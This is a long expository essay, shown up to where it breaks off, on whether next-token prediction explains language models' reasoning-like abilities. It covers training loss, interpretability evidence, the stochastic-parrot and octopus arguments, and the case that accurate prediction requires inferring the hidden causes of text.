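# Can next-token prediction explain the cognitive-looking abilities of language models?

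## The training objective and the abilities to be explained

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of their training consists of next-token prediction, repeated over an enormous body of text. The network receives the beginning of a passage and gives probabilities for the next small piece of text, called a token. A training program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Claude Shannon proposed generating text from word statistics in 1948, and for decades such models had only modest success. Their successors pass examinations and write working programs. People disagree about whether next-token prediction explains these abilities, and about whether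 it shows them to be less than they seem.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Before text reaches the network, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These pieces don't always match the units a linguist would choose. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokeniser, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 takes 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think this inconsistency explains much of why language models can struggle with multi-digit arithmetic. If they are right, this weakness has more to do with the format of the input than with prediction itself.

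A model that only ever predicts one token can still assign a probability to a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example of a text that begins "So long and thanks for". Its illustrative model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and, after "all", 0.77 to "the". The probability that the text continues "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

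*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also sets out the conversion in the other direction, from probabilities for whole texts to probabilities for the next token. The probability of a token after a given prefix is the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all texts that begin with the prefix. In probability theory, then, next-token prediction and modelling whole documents contain the same information, although critics sometimes treat next-token prediction as the more short-sighted task. What a network of limited size learns in practice is a separate issue.

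### The loss, and how training lowers it

Training needs a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For language models it is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the average over those two tokens is about 2.65. A network that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, as an untrained one roughly does, has a loss of 10.8 at every position. Doubling the right token's probability always lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.5 to 1. The logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum, so minimising next-token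 loss means finding the weights that make the training text most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

The usual method for lowering the loss is gradient descent. The training program works out how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch of text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the network produces raw scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which in this toy vocabulary of four words are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If "all" is the right answer, gradient descent raises its score in proportion to the missing 0.56 and lowers each other score in proportion to that word's probability. One step of size 1 on the scores alone would raise the probability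 of "all" from 0.44 to about 0.64 and cut the loss from 0.82 to 0.45. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out, the loss contains no explicit penalty for the wrong tokens; they lose probability only because the total has to stay at 1.

A real network uses the same weights for every text, so training cannot adjust each score independently. A change that improves the predictions for one passage also alters those for many others, and training keeps the changes that lower the average loss.

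Even the best possible model has some loss. Suppose that after a certain phrase the training text continues with "the" half the time and with "a" the other half. The best model gives each a probability of 0.5 and still has an average loss of 0.69 nats there. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 averages 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. In general, the loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot reduce. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, use this decomposition to point out that training pulls a model towards the distribution of its training text, but generic pretraining contains nothing that explicitly ties that distribution to correct answers.

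### What else goes into a model

Next-token prediction is only one part of the process that produces a chatbot, though people often use the term for the whole process. The training data matter at least as much as the objective. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences whose last word a model has to fill in. The loss formula is the same for every sentence, but completing "The square root of 4 is" takes a little mathematics, while completing a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a literary fact. Repeated exposure to sentences like "The professor said that he" may also teach the model to associate professors with men.

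The architecture is the layout of the network's computations. Most current language models are transformers, in which a mechanism called self-attention lets the computation at each position draw on earlier positions to differing degrees. The optimiser is the rule for changing the weights. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning uses one called AdamW with the standard cross-entropy loss.

Sampling happens after training. The trained model outputs probabilities, and a separate procedure picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token tends to produce generic and repetitive prose, so developers usually have the procedure draw at random from the distribution, often after sharpening it with a setting called temperature. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1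 raises it to 0.95, while the model's weights stay the same. During pretraining the model always receives the true earlier tokens, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and a model trained only this way is called a base model. Instruction tuning keeps the same cross-entropy loss but uses instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, judges (usually people) mark which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning or a related method makes the preferred kind of response more probable. The systems that most people use have had this further training, known as post-training, and some have also had reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a rule can check. It would therefore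 be a mistake to attribute everything they do to pretraining without further evidence.

### The abilities in question

"Cognitive-looking" abilities are those that would count as thinking in a person, but the term leaves open what they are in a machine. They include inference, arithmetic, planning and modeling a situation. Inference means drawing a conclusion that the text does not state. Planning means choosing the present step with a later one in mind, as a poet does when setting up a rhyme. Modeling a situation means keeping track of where things are, what has changed and who believes what.

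Perhaps the most surprising ability is in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model given a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new English sentence, will continue with a French translation. Jurafsky and Martin report that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance. They take this to mean that the examples mainly convey the task and the format of the output.

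In a study from April 2026, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran sixteen models with publicly downloadable weights on four sets of reasoning problems, including school word problems and competition mathematics. The models wrote out intermediate steps before answering. In base models, growing certainty during those steps did not reliably indicate progress towards the right answer, but this connection was generally stronger after post-training. So "the model reasons its way to an answer" may not describe a base model and its post-trained version equally well.

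*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, gives a more modest example. Anthropic's model Claude can predict where the next line break will fall in a page of text. To do this well, it has to keep something like a running count of the characters in the current line.

Test scores are weaker evidence for abilities than they look, because a system can pass a familiar test by remembering similar material. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes two studies of false-belief stories, in which the reader must work out what a misinformed character thinks. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the same kind of inference, and performance dropped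 significantly. GPT-3 is long out of date, and its failures don't show the limits of 2026 models, but newer models can also pass familiar tests by remembering similar material.

### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

The phrase "just a next-token predictor" may refer to a language model's training, the form of its output, or its internal workings.

Next-token prediction fully describes how base models are trained, but only part of how current chatbots are trained. According to *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, a book about the dangers of AI, early models such as GPT-2 were trained only to predict the next token, while modern models also receive other training. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) agree in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, but add that pretraining still used the vast majority of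 the data and computing power when they wrote.

The phrase "next-token prediction" accurately describes the output of all these models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines a large language model in the strict sense as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities but not this format. However, the format reveals little about what produced the output, since a mathematician typing a proof also produces it one character at a time. Shanahan had earlier written that a bare model "does not really know anything" because it only predicts sequences, and he wrote the 2024 paper partly because readers had taken him for a reductionist.

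As a description of mechanism, the phrase means that the network only looks up which tokens tend to follow which. That claim is empirical, and it could be false of a system that fits the other two descriptions. For example, Alexander reports that Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts line breaks. By his account, they found that it represents quantities such as the character count along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by something like rotating the curves. The task was next-token prediction, and Claude did it by keeping count geometrically. One narrow task can't show how Claude handles a physics problem, but it does show that a model trained to predict tokens doesn't necessarily just look up which tokens tend to follow which.

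Millière and Buckner call that kind of step the Redescription Fallacy. They compare arguing that a model cannot reason because it only predicts tokens to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers that strike strings. A critic would also have to show that a system of this description is inherently incapable of the capacity in question. Their defence does not justify inferring real thought from good answers alone, either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse flawlessly without thinking, because it had a stored reply for every possible question.

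### Evidence from inside the network

To identify a mechanism, researchers must examine the network's internal activity. A representation is a pattern of that activity that carries information about something and that later computation uses. Millière and Buckner add a condition from the philosophical literature, that the system must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the activity, such as whether a noun is singular. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the information may play no part in the output. Millière and Buckner compare this to ripples on a pond. A clever enough decoder might work out from the ripples which block letters somebody threw in, but the pond does not represent a word. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information, by changing the activity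 and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. In a common version, researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activity with the saved value from the first run. If the answer shifts from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information that the model uses to produce the answer.

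### Three answers

Some people hold that a system trained only to predict likely text can only imitate thought, however good the imitation becomes. To support this claim, they need to explain why no mechanism that such training could produce would amount to inference or understanding.

Others hold that the objective requires cognition, at least when the predictions are good enough. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a physicist's novel answer to a question, and argues that a model that could predict the answer the first time it appeared would have to reason about physics at least as well as the physicist. This is plausible, but it concerns a very accurate predictor, and it is unclear how much of the conclusion applies to networks that predict less accurately.

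The remaining answer is that the training objective does not settle the question. Hussain and colleagues write that the question needs more theoretical and empirical work, and Millière and Buckner think that a model's objective, architecture, size and training data are often insufficient to settle it. On this view, researchers have to study each ability separately and find out what the trained network computes when it displays that ability.

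## The argument that a next-word predictor cannot think or understand

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" usually mean it as an argument that the model has no thoughts or understanding. They seldom write the argument out. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of the argument, with different premises and conclusions.

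In the superfluity form, prediction already explains what the model does:

1. A model's behaviour is evidence of a mental state only if we need that state to explain the behaviour.
2. Next-token prediction on human text explains the behaviour completely.
3. So the behaviour is no evidence that the model has the mental state.

In the exclusion form, something about the model's history or make-up rules the capacity out:

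1. A system can understand language only if it has the right kind of history, such as having shared thoughts with other speakers.
2. A model that learned from text alone has no such history.
3. So the model does not understand language, however good its text is.

The exclusion argument has a stronger conclusion than the superfluity argument. Someone could accept the superfluity argument and still think that a model might have mental states that its text gives no evidence of. Both arguments can also start from what the model does when it runs, rather than from its training. For example, a critic might argue that a model cannot feel pain because pain requires a body and matrix multiplication happens without one.

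### Does prediction make mental explanations unnecessary?

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, a superfluity argument works only if the debunking explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first means rejecting the second. The debunking explanation must also be the better one.

Opponents of this argument think it is harder than critics assume to show that a mechanical explanation competes with a mental one. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve signals, and a friend can explain it by saying she was thirsty. Most people accept both explanations. A critic who says that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why nerve signals don't rule out thirst. Some philosophers do hold that thoughts cause nothing because physical causes are sufficient, but their argument applies to all mental causes, including any in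 language models.

The same difficulty affects explanations that appeal to training. Next-token prediction on broad data is a general description that covers many narrower tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that training on prediction can hardly make logical reasoning unnecessary, since some of the training consists of logical reasoning problems. They are right about the task, but their examples are weak. The Socrates syllogism must be among the most frequently printed arguments, so a model could complete it from memory. A prediction problem that a person would solve by reasoning may have a simpler solution, and the training objective rewards either one.

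Millière and Buckner's piano comparison, which they use against the redescription fallacy, also concerns whether the two descriptions compete, since the hammers and strings produce the harmony. They ask critics for a proof of incapacity, and such proofs exist for some simple models. A model that uses only the previous word cannot reliably predict whether "is" or "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet", because the verb depends on "keys", four words back. In this case, the description of how the model predicts is enough to establish the limit. Nobody has a comparable proof that a transformer, which can draw on the whole passage, cannot reason.

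Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the bare inference from "it predicts the next word" to "it cannot understand" the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. A more careful critic might add the premise that text prediction fully explains everything the system does. Cappelen and Dever think that nobody knows how to establish this premise, for language models or for brains, and that it is also circular. The critic either counts understanding questions among the things the system does, and so admits that the model understands, or excludes it, and so assumes the conclusion. The circularity objection seems too quick, because a critic can describe the behaviour neutrally, as producing certain strings of text, and then ask whether explaining those strings requires understanding. This is the superfluity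 argument again, and it still has to be answered on its merits.

### What a better explanation would have to explain

If the two explanations do compete, critics usually prefer the debunking one because it is simpler and assumes fewer things. But simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the debunking explanation predicts too little. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a character with a false belief. If the model used a general ability to work out what people believe, it should also succeed with other kinds of stories, which researchers can test. The explanation that the model predicts the next token is compatible with both success and failure on those stories.

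A critic might reply that the debunking explanation does predict that models will make mistakes when someone changes the story slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this prediction comes from a separate hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A next-token predictor could work that way or could have a general ability, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. They overstate their case when they compare the debunking explanation to explaining all human behaviour by "matter in motion". The objective does predict some behaviour, such as a tendency towards common wordings, but not enough to replace an account of the mechanism.

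Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a related point with two imaginary models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The baseball model can say who pitched well in the 1970s but is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction cannot account for this difference. The paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, also asks why a reductionist should stop at tokens, since the system can be further reduced to multiplying numbers, and hardly anyone concludes from this that a language model has nothing to do with words.

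Their main comparison is with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams set out in the 1960s and Richard Dawkins popularised. On this view, natural selection ultimately acts on genes, and organisms matter as the vehicles that carry them. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber object that genes have to work together in a genome. A "selfish" genetic element can spread by copying itself while damaging the genome that carries it, and biologists can explain this conflict only by considering selection on the genome as well as on the element. An organism's development also depends on its environment and on how its cells are arranged. They think the gene's-eye view was attractive because it explained how life is assembled, and people took this for an explanation of everything. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by producing one token after another, but explaining the paragraph's structure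 requires looking at the network of associations among tokens that the model has learned.

The comparison is a good reason to study what a model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that the model thinks. A critic could accept that the model has learned a network of associations and still call this a more elaborate kind of prediction. Some biologists also still defend the gene's-eye view, so it is a less settled example of failed reduction than the comparison implies.

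### Where the superfluity argument has force

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede one important exception, which is a model's reports of its own feelings. Human writing is full of first-person descriptions of pain, joy and confusion, so a model that has learned to continue such writing will produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything. They say that training on prediction plausibly explains these reports completely, and that this explanation does compete with the explanation that the model is conscious.

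A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can feel pain, and the system then produces the words "that hurts". If a system that feels pain would produce them 90% of the time and one that doesn't would produce them 1% of the time, Bayes' theorem raises the probability from 10% to about 91%. If training on human text instead makes a system that doesn't feel pain produce the words 80% of the time, the probability rises only to about 11%.

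Correct answers to new arithmetic problems, by contrast, are good evidence that a system has some mechanism for computing them, because a system without one would rarely get long, unfamiliar sums right, however much it had read. They are not evidence that the system experiences doing the computation. The strength of the superfluity argument thus depends on how easily a system could produce the behaviour without the capacity in question, which may differ for pain, arithmetic and belief.

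### Levels of description and levels of optimisation

One problem with "just" is that it mixes different kinds of description. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires descriptions at three levels. The computational level describes what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations it uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementational level describes the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it might work in binary. At the implementational level, it might contain gears or electronic circuits. Knowing that the machine adds, or that it has gears, is not enough to determine whether it carries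 decimal digits.

For a language model, "it predicts the next token" belongs roughly at Marr's computational level, since it describes the model's input and output. "It just multiplies matrices" is much closer to the implementational level. The dispute over whether models think is mostly about the algorithmic level in between, which neither phrase describes. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls it a level-of-description error to conclude that a model does not reason because it predicts tokens. He points out that the same argument would show that brains do not reason, because they "just" propagate electrical signals. However, he treats token prediction as the lowest layer of implementation, while it fits better at the top of Marr's scheme.

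In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander also objects to a confusion of levels, but he means levels of optimisation, the successive processes that shaped a system. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction. A genome has no room for a person's native vocabulary or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. Learning then shaped the circuits people think with. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction, the main process by which a model learns, to human learning. The trained network contains whatever circuits that process produced.

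He then considers a person solving a maths problem. Evolution shaped the person's brain by favouring ancestors who reproduced, but the steps of the solution, such as carrying the one and following the order of operations, have nothing to do with reproduction. Alexander also mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution optimised for having children. In each case, the criterion that shaped the system is a poor guide to what the system is doing now. He thinks critics wrongly rely on that criterion when they picture a model answering a question by consulting the odds that one fragment of a word follows another.

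Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off. Evolution corresponds to the AI companies, while the closer human counterpart of next-token prediction would be the brain's own learning, which he believes also works mainly by prediction. That is a substantial theory about brains, but the evolution analogy doesn't depend on it. He also doesn't rely on the common reply that chatbots have had training besides prediction, so his argument would apply to a base model.

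The argument refutes the inference from "this process selected for X" to "this system only does X". Alexander also says that the inside of an AI probably looks like a world-model, "the same as yours". The analogy with evolution cannot establish that, because the same selection could produce many different mechanisms. Pretraining, unlike evolution, rewards something very close to producing text that resembles the text of thinkers, so imitation is a more serious rival explanation for a chatbot's text than for a human's.

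### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known version of the exclusion argument comes from a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They define the meaning of an expression as its relation to something outside language, in particular to what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn that relation. This argument does not depend on reducing one level to another.

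Bender and Koller illustrate the claim with a story. Two people are stranded on separate islands and talk to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, which knows nothing of life on land, taps the cable. It listens until it can predict very accurately how each person will reply, then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing. One day the islander it is talking to faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. In Bender and Koller's view, it never understood the earlier conversations either.

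*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, applies a similar view to large language models. Much of the paper is about other problems, such as the environmental impact of training and the biases in text from the web. Its most famous passage describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and her colleagues write that the model produces text without any intention to communicate, any picture of the world or any idea of what the reader is thinking, because its training gave it no practice in conveying thoughts to anyone. They argue that people who find such text coherent are supplying the meaning themselves.

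The octopus story supports two claims. The first is that a system trained on form will eventually fail in a way that reveals its lack of understanding, as the octopus does with the bear. The second is that the system would lack understanding even if it never failed. The first claim has become less plausible, since current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears. They can do this partly because they were trained on field guides, accident reports and camping manuals, while the octopus had only two people's conversations to learn from. The second claim does not depend on any failure, and philosophers still dispute it.

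### Can text supply what the octopus lacked?

One reply is that text carries a great deal of information about the world. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, point out that people have spent centuries writing down what they learned from observation and experiment. The patterns in their texts partly reflect patterns in the things they describe. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, give the example of a text-only model that cannot see the letter c but can read that it is round like a circle with a piece missing on the right. Reading this description is not the same as seeing the letter, but Zimmerman and colleagues see no obvious reason why such descriptions could not become arbitrarily good approximations.

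Gomes and Shyam also deny that knowledge requires direct contact with its object. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is any knowledge from which someone successfully infers more. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, Johannes Kepler inferred from those observations that they move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton inferred his law of gravitation from Kepler's result. On Bird's view, Kepler's law was evidence for Newton even though Kepler had inferred it rather than observed it. People can also keep knowledge after forgetting the experience it came from. Someone may remember the melting point of lead, for example, but not where they learned it. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the islands differs in kind from human access to viruses or quarks. They think the octopus might come to know about life on land if it had enough time and the conversations were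 informative enough.

But they overlook that physicists, who have never perceived a quark, do perceive detectors and screens, and learned to read with the help of things they could see and touch. Their indirect knowledge rests on some direct contact. The octopus has no contact of its own with anything on land, and a text-only model has none with anything but text. The quark example therefore shows that many words need no direct contact with what they refer to, but not that a whole vocabulary can do without any. A defender of the octopus would have to say that the islanders' contact is enough, because their words pass it on. That position is reasonable, but it depends on a theory of meaning that many philosophers reject.

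Grzankowski and colleagues question both premises of the exclusion argument. A language model trained on text may still represent its reader. Writers' beliefs and intentions affect what they write, so representing them could help the model predict text, and post-training on human preferences could also lead it to represent what readers want. It is also unclear what understanding requires. Cognitive scientists disagree about whether a mind needs a body, for example, and an argument that assumes an answer will convince only people who already accept that answer.

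Some versions of the exclusion argument are nearly circular. Gilestro makes this criticism of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". In Gilestro's reconstruction, Floridi argues that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires engagement with meaning and the models process only the formal structure of text. The argument is valid, but whether models process only formal structure is the question in dispute. Unless some possible finding would count against that premise, we cannot learn anything about a particular model from the argument. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi specified what would count as such a finding.

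Several parts of the exclusion argument survive these replies. Gomes and Shyam concede that their case covers only knowledge that someone can state in sentences, which leaves out know-how such as riding a bicycle. A description of the letter c, or of pain, may also leave out something that people get from experience. If understanding means taking part in a community whose members make commitments and answer for them, accurate prediction is not enough for understanding. These points limit what a system could learn from text alone, so they apply less clearly to the many current models that also train on images. None of them implies that a text-trained model cannot draw a valid inference or work out a sum.

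### Seven claims under one label

"Stochastic parrot" has since become a slogan with many meanings. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note that it does not mean the same as "next-token predictor". Parrots mimic sounds and do not predict words, while a system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, separates seven claims that people make under the label and gives a verdict on each.

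| Version | What it claims about language models | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only reproduce how often tokens followed one another in the training text | Dead |
| Optimisation-artifact | Their apparent competence is a brittle surface pattern left over from training | Ill or dead |
| Unreasoning | Their internal process is the wrong kind to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
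| Frozen | They cannot revise beliefs, because their weights stay fixed in use | Dead |
| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Ill |
| Social-normative | They cannot answer for what they say, as a genuine reasoner must | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | They lack some non-computational ingredient, such as a soul | Unkillable |

According to the essay, people who disagree with one another can all endorse the slogan, and a critic who loses the argument over one version can switch to another without saying so. The versions also depend on next-token prediction to very different degrees. The frozen version would apply equally to any network with fixed weights, whatever its training objective. The social-normative version would apply even to a machine that reasoned perfectly, as long as society declined to hold it responsible.

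Some of the essay's verdicts are too quick. It says that language models are not Markovian, a term for processes in which the next step depends only on the present state. But a model with a fixed maximum input length does strictly fit that definition if its state is defined as the entire input. The idea that it looks up frequencies is still wrong. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four tokens, roughly 400,000 times the number of tokens in a training text of 15 trillion. A table of exact matches would usually have no entry for a new prompt of a few dozen tokens, so the model has to generalise somehow. The verdict on the frozen version is also disputable because it treats in-context learning and external memory as genuine changes of belief.

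### The best case for deflation

A more careful deflationist can object to how people talk about language models without claiming that the models are incapable of reasoning, as Murray Shanahan does. In a passage that Grzankowski, Downes and Forber quote, he calls it an engineering fact that a language model does next-token prediction, and adds that this "is sufficient for solving previously unseen reasoning problems". He cautions against words such as "believes" and "knows" because they may lead people to expect everything that goes with those words in a human being. Gilestro objects that people readily apply the same words to animals whose inner workings they understand no better. But a dog did not learn its behaviour from millions of descriptions of human belief, so it is less likely to give a misleading impression of having human beliefs.

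Others still defend the parrot image. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, argues that "stochastic" accurately describes how models are trained and used, and that "parroting" fits because the servers contain no conscious creature. The essay grants that language models are useful to millions of people and that newer training methods have improved them, but argues that this usefulness makes them harmful in schools, where students can use them to avoid mental effort. It is less persuasive about how models work. It describes a model as using a "statistical word ledger", which suggests a stored record of which words follow which, but offers no evidence that trained networks contain one. Even if models lack consciousness, that would not settle whether they can reason.

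Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the 2021 paper, no longer seem to share a single view. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender's 2025 book with Alex Hanna rejects words like "understanding" for these systems and calls them souped-up autocomplete. Mitchell has warned about autonomous AI agents in terms that imply abilities well beyond parroting.

Perhaps the deflationist's best remaining argument is that a model's history affects what we can infer from its behaviour. Gilestro imagines people recovering the same language model from an alien probe, knowing nothing about its training. He suspects that many of them would be more willing to call it intelligent than they are now. He accepts that knowing the history is a legitimate reason for caution, because a system trained to continue human text can sound human for reasons that would not apply to an alien machine.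 But the history is only indirect evidence about what the network computes, and it should count for less as researchers learn to examine the computation itself.

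## What accurate prediction requires a system to compute

Other people start from the same training objective as the critics and conclude that a good enough predictor has to do something like thinking. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hidden causes produce texts. They include events in the world and the writer's knowledge and intentions.
2. The beginning of a text carries information about these causes, and the causes affect what comes next.
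3. So the best possible predictor uses whatever information about the causes helps to predict the next token.
4. Training brings a language model close to the best possible predictor.
5. So a language model infers the hidden causes of its text, which takes something like thought.

The claim about the best possible predictor can be stated exactly in mathematics, but whether training gets close to that predictor is an empirical question. Even if it does, the conclusion does not follow, because the mathematics specifies only which probabilities the predictor should give. A system might arrive at those probabilities without doing anything that deserves to be called thought.

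### The murderer's name

The best-known illustration comes from a conversation between Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the day after GPT-4's release. In Alan Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever describes a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the criminal's name comes next. Predicting that name well seems to require following the plot. Sutskever concluded that as a model gets better at predicting such words, it understands the text better. Huang added that this takes "a fair amount of reasoning". Sutskever replied that reasoning is not very well defined, and that the models' reasoning was not yet at the level of some of their other abilities.

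Suppose the novel has eight equally likely suspects. A model that ignores the clues gives the right name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08 nats. A model that works out the answer from the clues and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, so using the clues lowers the loss at this token by 1.97 nats. A model can get some of this reduction without the clues. If it knew only that novelists avoid certain kinds of culprit, and could rule out four suspects this way, it would lower its loss by 0.69 nats. A model trained on a review that reveals the ending could lower its loss even more. The example shows that a model can lower its loss by identifying the murderer, but not how it would do so.

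Sutskever also mentioned an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network, of a type older than the transformer, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The reviewer's opinion is the kind of hidden cause the argument describes, since it affects the choice of words throughout the review, but it is very simple and much easier to infer than a murderer's identity.

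A model that learns the causes behind a text may also learn a distorted picture of the world. Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that language models learn causal structure somewhat as experimenters do, by comparing many contexts to find which differences change the next word. He adds that this structure matches the world only if the training texts are well chosen. If most writers repeat a popular myth, the model that best predicts their writing will repeat it too.

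### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the writers' abilities. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer could choose 101 and 103, then multiply them to get 10,403. A predictor sees 10,403 first and has to find the factors, which becomes impractical for sufficiently large primes. Similarly, a scientist reports the results of an experiment after seeing them, while a predictor has to guess them in advance. Someone making up nonsense words can say "mongo" without effort, but predicting that word would require detailed knowledge of how they think.

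*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a more practical example. Doctors record the histories and symptoms of patients with a new disease that the doctors don't understand. To predict the next symptom in these notes, a model would have to learn the pattern of the disease, even though the doctors could write the notes without knowing it.

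These examples show that the objective can reward abilities beyond those of humans. Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several commenters on his post object to this comparison, because a task has no single difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is far beyond any human, but GPT-2 could do the same task badly. Another commenter, who defends the post, reads it as claiming only that the objective continues to reward improvement beyond human ability. That claim is correct, and the positive argument relies on Yudkowsky's examples only to support it.

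The examples also differ in whether more computation would help. The number 10,403 determines its factors, so finding them only takes computation. If the speaker's past gives no hint of "mongo", no amount of computation will predict it, and the best predictor spreads its probability over many possible words. The exact result about optimal prediction accounts for the available information but not for the computation needed to use it.

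### The best predictor of a mixture

Suppose that several sources produce texts, and that source $k$ produces a share $w_k$ of them. A source could be a particular writer, a topic or a coin. The predictor knows how each source behaves, but not which one produced the text in front of it. After seeing a context $c$, it can calculate the probability of each source by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(k \mid c) = \frac{w_k\,P_k(c)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(c)}$$

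Here $P_k(c)$ is the probability that source $k$ would produce the context. The probability of the next token $x$ is then an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source now is:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\,P_k(x \mid c)$$

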